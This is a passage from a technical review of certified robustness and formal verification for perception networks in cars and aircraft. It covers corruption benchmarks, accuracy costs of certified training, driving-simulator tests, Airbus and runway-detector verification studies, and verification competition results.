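Their ImageNet results also show that scores on a corruption benchmark depend partly on how its makers saved the files. The noise-trained network classified 57% of images correctly when software applied the most severe Gaussian noise directly, but only 10% on the benchmark's published files, which hold the same noisy images after JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Averaged over all corruptions, compression reduced the advantage of noise training over ordinary training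 from 7.6 points to 3.9.

### Why robust networks lose in fog

A photograph combines coarse patterns (low spatial frequencies), such as the gradual brightening of the sky towards the horizon, with fine ones (high spatial frequencies), such as the grain of asphalt. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) points out that natural photographs contain very little power at high frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency. The noise therefore swamps fine detail but hardly affects coarse patterns. A network trained on noisy images presumably learns to rely on the coarse patterns, which fog, snow and changes of contrast alter.

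They tested this idea on three kinds of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier. To each test image they added a single-frequency wave pattern with an L2 length of 4, then computed certificates. The average certified radius was high when the wave was fine, but below 0.3 for all three classifiers when the wave was coarse or of middling frequency. Changes of equal L2 length thus had very different effects, and the coarse ones, which resemble weather, reduced the certified radius most.

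A second reason is geometric and also applies to L-infinity training. Uniform haze replaces each pixel value x with (1 − t)x + ta, where a is the grey level of the haze and t is its share of the light. The same haze over two images therefore multiplies every pixel difference between them by 1 − t. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.212 apart in L-infinity. In haze with t = 0.75 they are 0.053 apart, so balls of the usual radius, 0.031, around them overlap. A network that was robust within that radius around both hazy images would have to give them the same label.

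Robust training uses only clear images, so it does not require a network to be robust around hazy ones. But a network that has learned to ignore pixel differences of 0.03 in clear weather will probably ignore them in haze too, where a pedestrian may differ from the road by no more than that. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not distinguish it from the one based on frequency.

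### Certified networks on corrupted images

Sun and colleagues also tested smoothed classifiers on the corruption benchmarks. For each corrupted image they ran the usual vote and computed the certified radius, counting it as zero if the label was wrong. The average radius over all images falls when the classifier makes more errors or when its correct votes become less decisive. The table compares standard noise training with their remedy, described below. The noise had σ = 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 for ImageNet.

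| Test images | CIFAR-10, noise training | CIFAR-10, remedy | ImageNet, noise training | ImageNet, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| Noise, pixelation, compression | 0.435 | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.567 |
| Blur and distortion | 0.353 | 0.473 | 0.228 | 0.387 |
| Brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow | 0.301 | 0.384 | 0.155 | 0.239 |

With standard noise training, the average certified radius falls by 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 74% on ImageNet when the images show weather or lighting changes. Sun and colleagues conclude that such classifiers are not ready for real-world use. They also rule out the possibility that the weather images are too hard to classify, because networks that other researchers made robust without certificates remained highly accurate on them.

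FourierMix, the paper's proposed remedy, changes training images at all frequencies, by random amounts in proportion to what each image already contains, and penalises the network for inconsistent predictions on different versions of one image. It raises every figure in the table, but on ImageNet the radius on weather and lighting images is still 68% below the radius on clean ones. Most of the gain on those images comes from the consistency penalty, since noise training with a similar penalty but no frequency mixing reaches 0.220, against 0.239 for the full method.

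Smoothing depends on noise training, so its weakness in fog might not extend to networks certified by bound propagation. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained such networks with six certified-training methods, at L-infinity radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and tested them on MNIST-C, which applies fifteen corruptions to handwritten digits. Certified training did better than ordinary training on every corruption except brightness, where adversarial training also failed. It helped most on corruptions where ordinary training did badly, and it sometimes helped where adversarial training did not, such as on digits reduced to their outlines.

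This is the best evidence that certified training itself carries over, but two details weaken the case for vehicles. The one failure was on brightness, the corruption most like what a camera meets when the sun comes out. Methods with higher certified accuracy also did not carry over noticeably better, and a larger training radius made little difference in most cases. If robustness inside the ball caused the improvement, more of it should produce more improvement. Mao and colleagues claim only that certified training "has the potential" to improve performance on corrupted images. Digits on a plain background are also very different from street scenes.

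### The price in ordinary accuracy

The same benchmark shows most clearly how much certification reduces accuracy, because Mao and colleagues trained one small convolutional network with every method and tuned each method carefully. The table shows the certified method with the highest accuracy on clean images, with radii measured in the L-infinity norm.

| Images and radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
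|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.18% | 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

Certified training reduces accuracy on ordinary images only slightly for digits. On CIFAR-10, it more than doubles the error rate at 2/255, from 8.73% to 21.18%, and raises it to 45.72% at 8/255. Most of the loss at 8/255 comes from making the network's robustness provable, since adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 12.6 points and certified training lowers it by another 24.4. The certified network was also less resistant to known attacks, keeping 36.0% accuracy under attack compared with 42.5% for the best adversarially trained network. Its advantage is that its robustness can be proved.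 When Mao and colleagues tried to certify the first ten images for each adversarially trained network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, they succeeded on none.

The comparison may even make certified training look better than it is, because engineers who don't need a proof can use larger networks. The larger, ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Ford and colleagues' study reached about 95% accuracy.

Suppose a system classifies 10,000 images, 1,000 of them taken in degraded conditions. *From Snow to Rain* (2026), a comparison of training methods for recognising traffic signs, notes that networks trained only on clean images can lose more than half their accuracy under natural corruptions. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 network loses exactly half, it gets 54.4% of the degraded images wrong. It then makes about 786 errors on the 9,000 clear images and 544 on the degraded ones, or 1,330 in total. The network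 certified at 2/255 makes 2,118, even on the generous assumption that it loses no accuracy in degraded conditions.

| Share of images in degraded conditions | Errors per 10,000, ordinary network | Errors per 10,000, certified network (2/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 873 | 2,118 |
| 10% | 1,329 | 2,118 |
| 27% | 2,105 | 2,118 |
| 50% | 3,155 | 2,118 |

The network certified at 2/255 breaks even when about 27% of the images are degraded, and the one certified at 8/255 does so at 81%. But an error in fog may be more dangerous than one in sunshine. If one image in ten is degraded, the 2/255 network does less harm overall once an error in degraded conditions counts at least 3.4 times as much as one in clear conditions. That weight is not absurd, so certified training would be defensible if the generous assumption held.

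The measurements give little reason to believe that pixel-norm robustness carries over to fog or low contrast. In Ford and colleagues' figures, the adversarially trained network is less accurate than the ordinary one in both clear conditions and fog, so the ordinary network does better whatever the share of foggy images and however errors are weighted. Robustness is more likely to carry over to noise, such as that from a camera at night, and to blur.

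Some measures of carry-over hide this loss of accuracy. Mao and colleagues divide accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, and *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) uses a similar ratio for shifts of all kinds. The choice of measure hardly matters for digits, because every network is about 99% accurate on clean images, but it matters elsewhere. Suppose an ordinary network gets 91% of clear images right and 75% of foggy ones, while a certified network gets 54% and 50%. The certified network has the higher ratio, 0.93 against 0.82, even though it is less accurate in both kinds of weather.

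### Natural shifts and unfamiliar objects

Simulated corruptions are convenient because each corrupted image keeps the true label of the original. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) therefore calls them safe, even when their pixel norm is large. However, a training method can overfit to them. The same paper reports that training on ImageNet-C, or on other altered images, can tune a network to particular types of corruption, and that a second benchmark with ten new types was created partly in response. Sun and colleagues saw this overfitting with AutoAugment, an automated recipe for altering training images. Adding it to noise training raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C from 0.363 to 0.372 but lowered it on the newer set of corruptions from 0.314 to 0.304.

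If robustness gains do not reliably carry over from one synthetic test set to another, they should be even less likely to carry over to real-world changes. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet networks, including ordinary, pre-trained and adversarially trained ones, under attacks and on images from outside the training distribution. Within a given architecture, it found a trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes in images. Adversarial training improved robustness to attacks, while pre-training on more data, or on unlabelled data, improved robustness to natural changes. The study was not about certified networks, but if the trade-off extends to them, a carmaker with a fixed budget would improve performance in unfamiliar surroundings more by adding more varied images than by robust training.

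Certified accuracy may not carry over from one test set to another either. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained the same networks from different random starting points and found that certified robustness varied by more than many published improvements. It then checked whether networks that did better than average on one test set also did so on another. The correlation was strong for handwritten digits and weak for identifying frost on Mars. Choosing the training run with the best certified accuracy on one test set may therefore give a network that is no better than the others on new images.

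*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which improves on earlier certified training methods, acknowledges that high certified accuracy does not generally guarantee robustness to other kinds of change, or to the same small changes when the images come from a strongly shifted distribution.

The evidence is thinnest for new objects. The corruption experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues use only the classes on which the networks were trained, so a dog in fog still has a correct label. An overturned lorry, or an animal that was never in the training data, may not fit any of the network's labels. A classifier must then choose a wrong one, and a detector will probably report nothing. Certified accuracy is undefined for such an image because there is no correct label to certify. Resistance to small pixel changes seems unlikely to help the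 network notice that an object is unfamiliar, and a stable wrong answer could be harder for the rest of the vehicle to detect than one that changes from frame to frame. These are conjectures, which a test of certified detectors on unfamiliar obstacles could refute.

### Sun, fog and altered signs in a driving simulator

The most detailed recent tests of driving perception use ordinary networks, so they measure the size of the problem but not the benefit of certification. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) drove a car at 48 km/h towards a stop sign in the CARLA driving simulator. They used five common detectors, all trained on a general collection of photographs, to find the sign. A scene counted as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached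 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

The first set of tests combined three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenes. A second set of 1,056 scenes used more extreme weather, further obstacles, and signs with graffiti or adversarial patches. The detectors passed in a significant portion of the scenes. Among the weather settings, fog and sun height mattered most. The table lists some of the failures the study examines in detail.

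| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it passed 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance hiding part of the sign | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Rain by day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, ambulance | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Downpour and fog at dusk, tree in front of the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |

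At 48 km/h a car travels 13.4 metres in the one-second reaction time the study assumes. In the first of these scenes, it would start braking as it reached the sign, and in the others it would pass the sign before braking. The study used the dry-road stopping distance in every scene, which understates the danger in the rainy ones. With the study's own figure for wet asphalt, the car needs 50.7 metres to stop.

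The weather in the first scene is perfect, and the detectors failed because an ambulance covered part of the sign, which is a large change in any pixel norm. A certificate for the frame at 25.55 metres would have guaranteed only that the detector would still miss the sign after small pixel changes.

One of the other failures supports the defenders of robustness. In clear weather, the researchers altered the contrast, texture and colour of the sign. The average confidence was about 0.65 until the car was 34.55 metres away, then dropped to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres, where the five detectors largely agreed on the low value. The car covers those three metres in less than a quarter of a second. Shankar and colleagues found similar reversals between neighbouring video frames of ordinary subjects. Sensitivity to small natural changes is therefore a weakness of current networks, but certificates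 seldom cover such changes because they are large in pixel norms.

The pass mark in these tests, an average confidence of 0.75 across the detectors, is strict in one respect. If three detectors were 95% confident and two detected nothing, the average would be 0.57 and the scene would fail, although a car running any of the three would have stopped. The researchers chose 0.75 for this experiment and do not offer it as a general safety limit. They also ran a much smaller test with a real vehicle and report that its perception degraded as the simulation had led them to expect.

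### Shadows and reflections that look like lanes

Weather degrades the whole image, whereas a shadow or a strip of wet tarmac can add a pattern that looks like a lane marking. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test set of such illusions called LanEvil++. They drew on American and British crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and obstructed views among the causes of accidents. They modelled 14 types of illusion at five levels of severity in 94 editable CARLA scenes. The lane detectors' training set had 40,000 images without illusions, and the test set had 50,292 images.

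On average the detectors lost 5.27% in accuracy and 10.49% in F1 score, which also penalises false lane detections. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, by 7.20%. Vision-language models that answer questions about the road lost 2.03% on a score assigned by another language model. These losses are much smaller than those of some CIFAR-10 networks in thick fog, but an average over images doesn't show whether errors repeat in consecutive frames. A shadow can run beside the car for hundreds of metres, so a detector that mistakes its edge for a lane line may repeat the mistake in every frame, in which case a tracker cannot use other frames to correct it.

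A shadow is also a common change that can fall outside every certified ball. Darkening one-twentieth of a 224-by-224 colour image by a fifth of the brightness scale moves the image by about 17 in L2 and by 51 grey levels in L-infinity. The detectors in this study were not certified, so it doesn't directly measure whether pixel-norm robustness carries over to shadows. The frequency results don't clearly predict this either, because a shadow has a broad dark area, which is a coarse pattern, and a sharp edge, which is partly a fine one.

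Both road studies point to an alternative to pixel-norm training, which is to train on the conditions that cause errors. Zhang and colleagues retrained the lane detectors on hard examples and report an improvement of 4.23% under illusions. For traffic signs, *From Snow to Rain* compares simple hand-made alterations with a learned generator that adds snow texture or rain streaks to clean images. Training can then use random samples from the generator, the samples that most confuse the network, or a mixture. The argument for the generator is that hand-made alterations miss much of the variety in real weather and often fail when the corruption is severe. However, a network trained on generated rain may still overfit to patterns specific to the generator.

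### From image scores to driving

The simulated conditions only approximate real weather. Corruption benchmarks add fog as a layer over a finished photograph. In real fog, distant cars fade more than near ones, headlights scatter, and drops collect on the lens. CARLA models some of these effects, including reduced visibility, but a few settings control its fog. Weather also changes the scene, as when pedestrians carry umbrellas in the rain and the wet road reflects brake lights. A benchmark that varies one factor at a time leaves out such combinations, so its scores could be too high or too low for a given road.

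Accuracy on single images is also an indirect measure of driving safety, since many wrong labels never lead to a hazardous event. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "AI-to-system semantic gap". Its testbed therefore reports collision rates and the share of a route that the car completes, alongside the perception networks' scores. The gap weakens the arguments both for and against robust training. The CIFAR-10 figures count every wrong label equally, so they do not show whether a certified network's extra errors would be harmless or would be missed pedestrians.

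Zhang and colleagues had two complete driving systems, OpenPilot and LMDrive, steer a simulated car through the lane illusions. Some of the wrong decisions ended in accidents, so the planner does not always correct such errors. Neither system had a certified lane detector. Repeating the drives with a certified detector, and with an ordinary one of the same size as a control, would directly measure how certified training affects collisions.

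## Formal verification studies of aircraft and road-vehicle perception

A driving test with a certified detector is possible only if a verifier can handle the detector. Engineers have run verifiers on networks that label objects on the tarmac, find runways and read road signs, and their results show how large a network current verifiers can handle. One of the most detailed of these studies, from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, examines the prototype classifier for taxiing aircraft.

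### The Airbus taxiing classifier

The images come from 400 flights that Airbus filmed over two years for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. Elboher and colleagues took greyscale crops of 224 by 224 pixels, each centred on one object, and shrank them to 32 by 32. The network has 1,024 inputs and about 8,000 ReLU units. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and the verification covered only those 1,145.

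Marabou, a verification program, checked each image for robustness to noise, brightness and contrast changes. The noise queries allowed any change within an L-infinity ball, and the brightness queries moved all pixels by the same amount. The contrast queries shrank or grew every pixel's difference from a fixed grey level of 0.2585 by up to a given fraction. Marabou either proves that no permitted change alters the label or returns a counterexample. It had 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image.

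Skipping questions whose answers followed from earlier results saved much of this time. A counterexample within a small limit lies within every larger one, and a proof for a large limit covers every smaller one. To test noise and brightness together, the algorithm starts with the most noise and the smallest brightness limit. It lowers the noise after a counterexample and raises the brightness limit after a proof, so it follows the border between combinations with a proof and those with a counterexample without testing them all. This settled 59% of the noise and brightness questions without a call to Marabou, and a binary search settled 62% of the contrast questions.

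| Permitted change (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Images | Proved | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise up to 0.15 | 1,097 | 4 | 1,036 | 57 |
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise up to 0.05 with brightness up to 0.1 | 1,097 | 194 | 371 | 532 |
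| Contrast up to 10% | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |

The noise and brightness rows omit 48 images whose analysis timed out. The undecided column is the number left after subtracting the proved and broken images.

The noise ball of 0.1 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.1, so the 24 images whose label such a shift changes are among the 829 whose label noise changes. No brightness shift of that size changes the label of the other 805. Testing only the ball would guarantee robustness to brightness shifts for 14 images, while testing brightness directly guarantees it for 1,073. Failing the ball test is therefore very little evidence about how the network handles a physical change inside the ball. The same holds for contrast. A 10% change moves a pixel by at most 0.074, so it also lies inside the ball, and the proof succeeded for 1,103 of 1,145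 images.

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast, which they find somewhat reassuring because outdoor lighting is hard to predict. The noise ball contains the brightness shifts, so the direction of the gap was certain in advance, but its size is informative.

The comparison between brightness and contrast is more informative about the network, since neither family contains the other. The paper describes the classifier's robustness to the two as similar. At the largest limit that both tests share, however, contrast changes break 27% of images and brightness shifts break 13%, even though a 50% contrast change moves no pixel by more than 0.37. Uniform haze lowers contrast, so a developer might reasonably add hazy images to the training set first. Airbus does not intend to install this network and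 is developing more robust ones, partly with the help of such analyses. The results best support using these analyses to find weaknesses during development.

The noise results are harder to interpret. The smallest limit in the table, 0.05, is 12.75 grey levels. Researchers usually allow 8 levels for photographs, and the table doesn't show how the network performs at that limit. Elboher and colleagues relate noise to the camera's sensor, but a counterexample shows only that one particular pattern fools the network, not that a sensor would ever produce it. Shrinking the crop from 224 to 32 pixels a side merges 49 pixels into one. If the software averages them, independent sensor noise falls to a seventh. The ideal camera's noise at dusk, a standard deviation of about 0.025, would then be about 0.004, and the 0.05 limit would let every pixel change by up to 14 standard deviations.

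Marabou left about half of the images undecided at a noise limit of 0.05, even with up to 6.25 hours for each question. Successful proofs took 80 seconds on average for brightness shifts of up to 0.1, which have one unknown, and 1,887 seconds for noise of up to 0.1, which has 1,024. The study shows that exact verification is feasible for a network of this size when the question has few unknowns, but only partly feasible for a full pixel-norm ball.

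The 197 images that the network mislabelled received no certificates. Certified accuracy with these images included is 80% for brightness shifts of up to 0.1, 17.5% for noise of up to 0.05 and 1% for noise of up to 0.1. If one of the 197 shows a person whom the network labels Negative, the proofs do not cover that error. They also do not show that an aircraft would find the person, because the crops were already centred on the objects.

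### What a detector's certificate has to cover

A detector's certificate must guarantee that the predicted box stays in roughly the right place. Engineers measure this by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

A common IoU threshold is 0.5, which is lenient for some purposes. A box of the right size can slide up or down by a third of its height and still meet that threshold. Suppose a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road sees a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres, and the planner estimates distance from the lower edge of the box. If the box slides up by a third of its height, the planner places the pedestrian at about 34 metres, an error that a certificate for an IoU of 0.5 would permit.

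A proof must also show that the detector does not lose the object. The software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold, so at least one well-placed box must score at or above that threshold for every image in the ball. Depending on the vehicle, the proof may also need to rule out false boxes, since a phantom obstacle can make a car brake.

The hardest part of a detector to verify is non-maximum suppression, which runs after the network. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for one object, and this step removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. A tiny change in scores can alter the result. Suppose one box fits a pedestrian well and scores 0.81, while an overlapping box that also takes in a litter bin scores 0.80. If a pixel change reverses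 their order, the step keeps the worse box and deletes the better one. A proof about the final list has to cover every order of scores that can occur in the perturbation ball. It also has to cover two people standing close together, since the step may delete one person's box as a duplicate of the other's.

### Proofs for runway detection

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first of these requirements for a camera-based landing aid. Noémie Cohen of Airbus, who also worked on the taxiing classifier, is not the Cohen who introduced randomized smoothing. The method uses bound propagation to find a range for each of the box's four coordinates, then calculates the lowest IoU that a box within those ranges can have.

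In the second step, ordinary interval arithmetic gives too low a bound on the IoU. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and each edge of the predicted box may be off by up to one pixel either way. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest possible overlap, 64 square pixels, with the largest possible predicted box, 144. The combined area is then 100 + 144 − 64 = 180, which gives a lower bound of about 0.36, below the pass mark. This bound is too low because of the dependency problem, since no single box has both the smallest overlap and the largest area. Noémie Cohen and colleagues prove that the IoU falls whenever any one edge moves away from its true position, whatever the other edges do. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, and checking the 16 combinations gives the exact minimum, here 0.64.

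The tests used synthetic colour images, 256 by 256 pixels, of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles (roughly 600 to 2,000 metres). The network had three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The table shows how often the method proved an IoU of at least 0.5 with the tightest bounds. The conversion to grey levels assumes the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1.

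| Permitted change | In grey levels | Images proved |
|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.0004 | 0.10 | 97.2% |
| Noise up to 0.0006 | 0.15 | 75.0% |
| Noise up to 0.0008 | 0.20 | 27.8% |
| Brightness up to 0.004 | 1.0 | 94.4% |
| Brightness up to 0.006 | 1.5 | 86.1% |
| Brightness up to 0.008 | 2.0 | 66.7% |

Replacing the exact calculation in the second step with interval arithmetic lowers the share proved at the smallest noise level in the table from 97.2% to 25.0%. The sample is small, since the researchers selected only 40 images, and the percentages are consistent with a denominator of 36.

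All of these noise limits are smaller than a camera's rounding error of up to half a grey level, so the proofs would not cover even that error. The images without a proof may still be robust.

Noémie Cohen and colleagues found that instability was concentrated where the aircraft was far from the runway. There, the lower bound on the IoU dropped to 0.34 under a brightness shift of up to 0.002, half a grey level. This is partly because IoU is sensitive to small shifts when boxes are small. The runway boxes cover between 70 and 706 pixels, and a box of 7 by 10 pixels fails the pass mark if it moves sideways by two and a half pixels. The researchers call the network a toy model and propose either a separate safety mechanism at long range or certified training. They also ask at what distance a detector should be expected to be stable, which only the designers of the landing aid can answer.

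The network outputs only the four coordinates of one box. It has no confidence score and always reports exactly one runway, so the proofs cannot address a missed runway or a duplicate. The study leaves non-maximum suppression and larger detectors, such as the widely used YOLO family, to future work.

A complete landing aid would have a second network that finds the runway's corners inside the box detected by the first. Noémie Cohen and colleagues combine their results with proofs that Kouvaros and co-authors published in 2023 for such a network. The first network is provably stable on all images for noise of up to 0.0002, but the second only for noise of up to 0.00000001, so they take the smaller number for the pair. They call this combination naive, and it leaves a gap because the first network's box determines which part of the picture the second network sees. The second proof carries over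 to the whole system only if it covers every crop that the first network might choose within the noise bound.

### Larger networks in the verification competition

The annual competition between verification programs best shows how far these methods scale, because its organisers run every program on equal-cost hardware with fixed time limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 25 sets of problems, each with a limit of at most six hours. A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

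The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on the problem sets closest to vehicle perception and on one large photograph classifier. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

| Network | Input values | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 |
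| Reduced YOLO detector | 8,112 | not given reliably | 72 | 61 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 |

The competition counts a question as solved whether the program proves or disproves the property, but only proofs help a safety argument. The winner solved 100% of the Collins Aerospace questions and 96% of the traffic-sign questions without proving any property in either set.

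The traffic-sign classifiers do badly even at the smallest radius, although two of the three label more than 95% of German test signs correctly. Their designers restricted most of the weights to +1 or −1 so that the networks would run on modest hardware. Each was tested on three images at five L-infinity radii from 1 to 15, presumably in grey levels, which gives nine questions at radius 1. Only two of the 45 questions remained unresolved, so the winner found counterexamples for at least seven of those nine.

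The 125 transformer proofs do not measure certified accuracy, because images for which an attack succeeded and images that a simple method could certify were excluded first, leaving only the difficult ones. The permitted change was one grey level. The two networks have only two or three layers and label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

The YOLO questions come closest to road perception. The designers replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network that takes a 52-by-52 colour image and proposes 845 candidate boxes. The property holds if at least one box still reports the same object with a score above a threshold. This addresses missed objects, and a proof rate of 85% is encouraging for a network trained to resist attacks. But the property applies to the network's raw output, before any duplicate removal, so a box that satisfies it might not reach the planner.

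The VGG-16 row may give a misleading impression of scale. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved 17 of 18 properties, but some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change, while others allowed all 150,528 values to change. The difficulty depends on how much of the input can vary as well as on the number of parameters.

Verification programs also make mistakes. One problem set consisted of 50 properties that its designers knew to be false, with counterexamples that are hard to find. CORA, a competing program, wrongly reported 18 of them as proved, and NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12. The competition's winner found counterexamples to all 50, but its developers had written the problem set. NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100 images, but counterexamples contradicted 19 of them when the organisers allowed a tiny rounding tolerance. NNV can also use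 a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so the 71 proofs it reported for the YOLO detector may not be proofs in the strict sense.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN also won the next edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026. In earlier editions, a tolerance for rounding could let one program prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The organisers now require a counterexample to violate the original property exactly, on a fixed reference system, before it can refute another program's proof. They acknowledge that rounding in the reference system can still decide borderline cases.

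The 2026 edition also introduced a new language for stating properties. Unlike the old one, it can express a property that involves several networks or several runs of the same network, which would let engineers state a requirement for a runway finder and a corner finder together. Being able to state such a requirement does not mean that programs can prove it for networks of useful size.

### Proofs over positions and distances

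Two of the 2025 problem sets do not use pixel balls. In one, a generator network turns four numbers into a picture of a taxiway. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. A second network uses the picture to control the aircraft. The verifier treats both as a single network with four inputs, so one proof covers a whole range of positions and headings. The property to be proved was that the controller's output stays close to that of a simple linear formula. Six of the seven programs solved all 60 questions, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one.

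The other problem set does the same for a road. One network generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second estimates the distance from the image. The winner proved that the estimate stays within the permitted range for 9 of the 21 questions and found counterexamples for the other 12. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but each question has only five unknowns.

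Proofs that use an image generator concern distances and angles, which matter to a vehicle, and they cover far larger image changes than any pixel ball. Their weakness is that they cover only images the generator can produce. Four or five numbers can describe the aircraft's position and some variation in the scenery, but a generator trained only on empty taxiways will not produce an image of a fuel truck parked across one. The proofs also do not establish how closely the generated images resemble what a real camera records.

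When researchers start from real geometry, the changes they can verify can be very small. The questions for one set of indoor scenes covered camera movements such as a shift of up to a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or back. The winning verifier proved 94 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in five. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second.

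### The gap to networks in vehicles

Carmakers publish little about the size of their networks, so comparing input sizes is more reliable. A colour camera frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has about 6.2 million values, roughly 6,000 times as many as the Airbus classifier's input and 770 times as many as the reduced YOLO detector's. Software may shrink the frame, but shrinking it too far makes distant pedestrians disappear. Among the perception networks in the competition, the Collins Aerospace network has the input size closest to a real camera's. The programs found only counterexamples for that network, which is easier than proving that none exist because one image is enough.

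The gap widens with vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, because they typically have billions of parameters. Researchers already test such models on questions about the road. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that most exact methods work only on models much smaller than those in practical use, so they use randomized smoothing. Because the model answers in sentences, a second model sorts the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless", and smoothing then works as it does for an ordinary classifier. For a robot, the classes could be a fixed list of commands, such as moving forward or stopping.

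The experiments tested whether LLaVA 1.6, an open model, would keep refusing harmful requests when someone altered an accompanying picture. The certified radii were similar to those for ordinary image classifiers. Computing one certificate from 1,000 noisy copies of a picture took about 38 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards. Using 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and gave about 60% of the radius. A car at 50 km/h travels 530 metres in 38 seconds and 39 metres in 2.8 seconds. At the noise level used, 0.5, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 1.2.

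The guarantee also depends on the second model's errors. Seferis and colleagues prove that an unknown error rate below one half does not invalidate the guarantee, but their proof assumes that the second model mistakes each class for the other equally often. Suppose 60% of a driving model's answers mean "brake", and the second model recognises all of these but also reads a fifth of the remaining answers as "brake". Then 68% of the votes are for "brake", and the calculated radius rises from 0.13 to 0.23. Limiting the driving model to a fixed list of commands reduces this risk, because simple software can then read its answers without a second model.

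## Certificates for brightness, rotation and other named image changes

A verifier needs a network and a set of images, and the set doesn't have to be a pixel-norm ball. Critics say the ball is the wrong set for weather and motion. An engineer can therefore keep the proof and replace the ball with the images that one described change can produce. Write φ(x, α) for the image that results when a change of size α alters the image x, for example a brightness shift of 0.1 or a rotation of 5 degrees. A named-change certificate is a proof that

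$$F(\varphi(x, \alpha)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ in a stated range}.$$

The unknown is now α, usually one or two numbers, instead of thousands of pixel values. But the proof depends on φ being a good model of how the change alters the image.

### Brightness and contrast as one extra input

Elboher and colleagues used the simplest method on the Airbus taxiing classifier, adding a new layer in front of the network. For brightness, this layer holds a copy x′ of the image and a number b, and it passes x′ + b to the network's original first layer. The engineer fixes x′ to the image and lets b range between −β and β. The verifier then analyzes an ordinary network with a single unknown.

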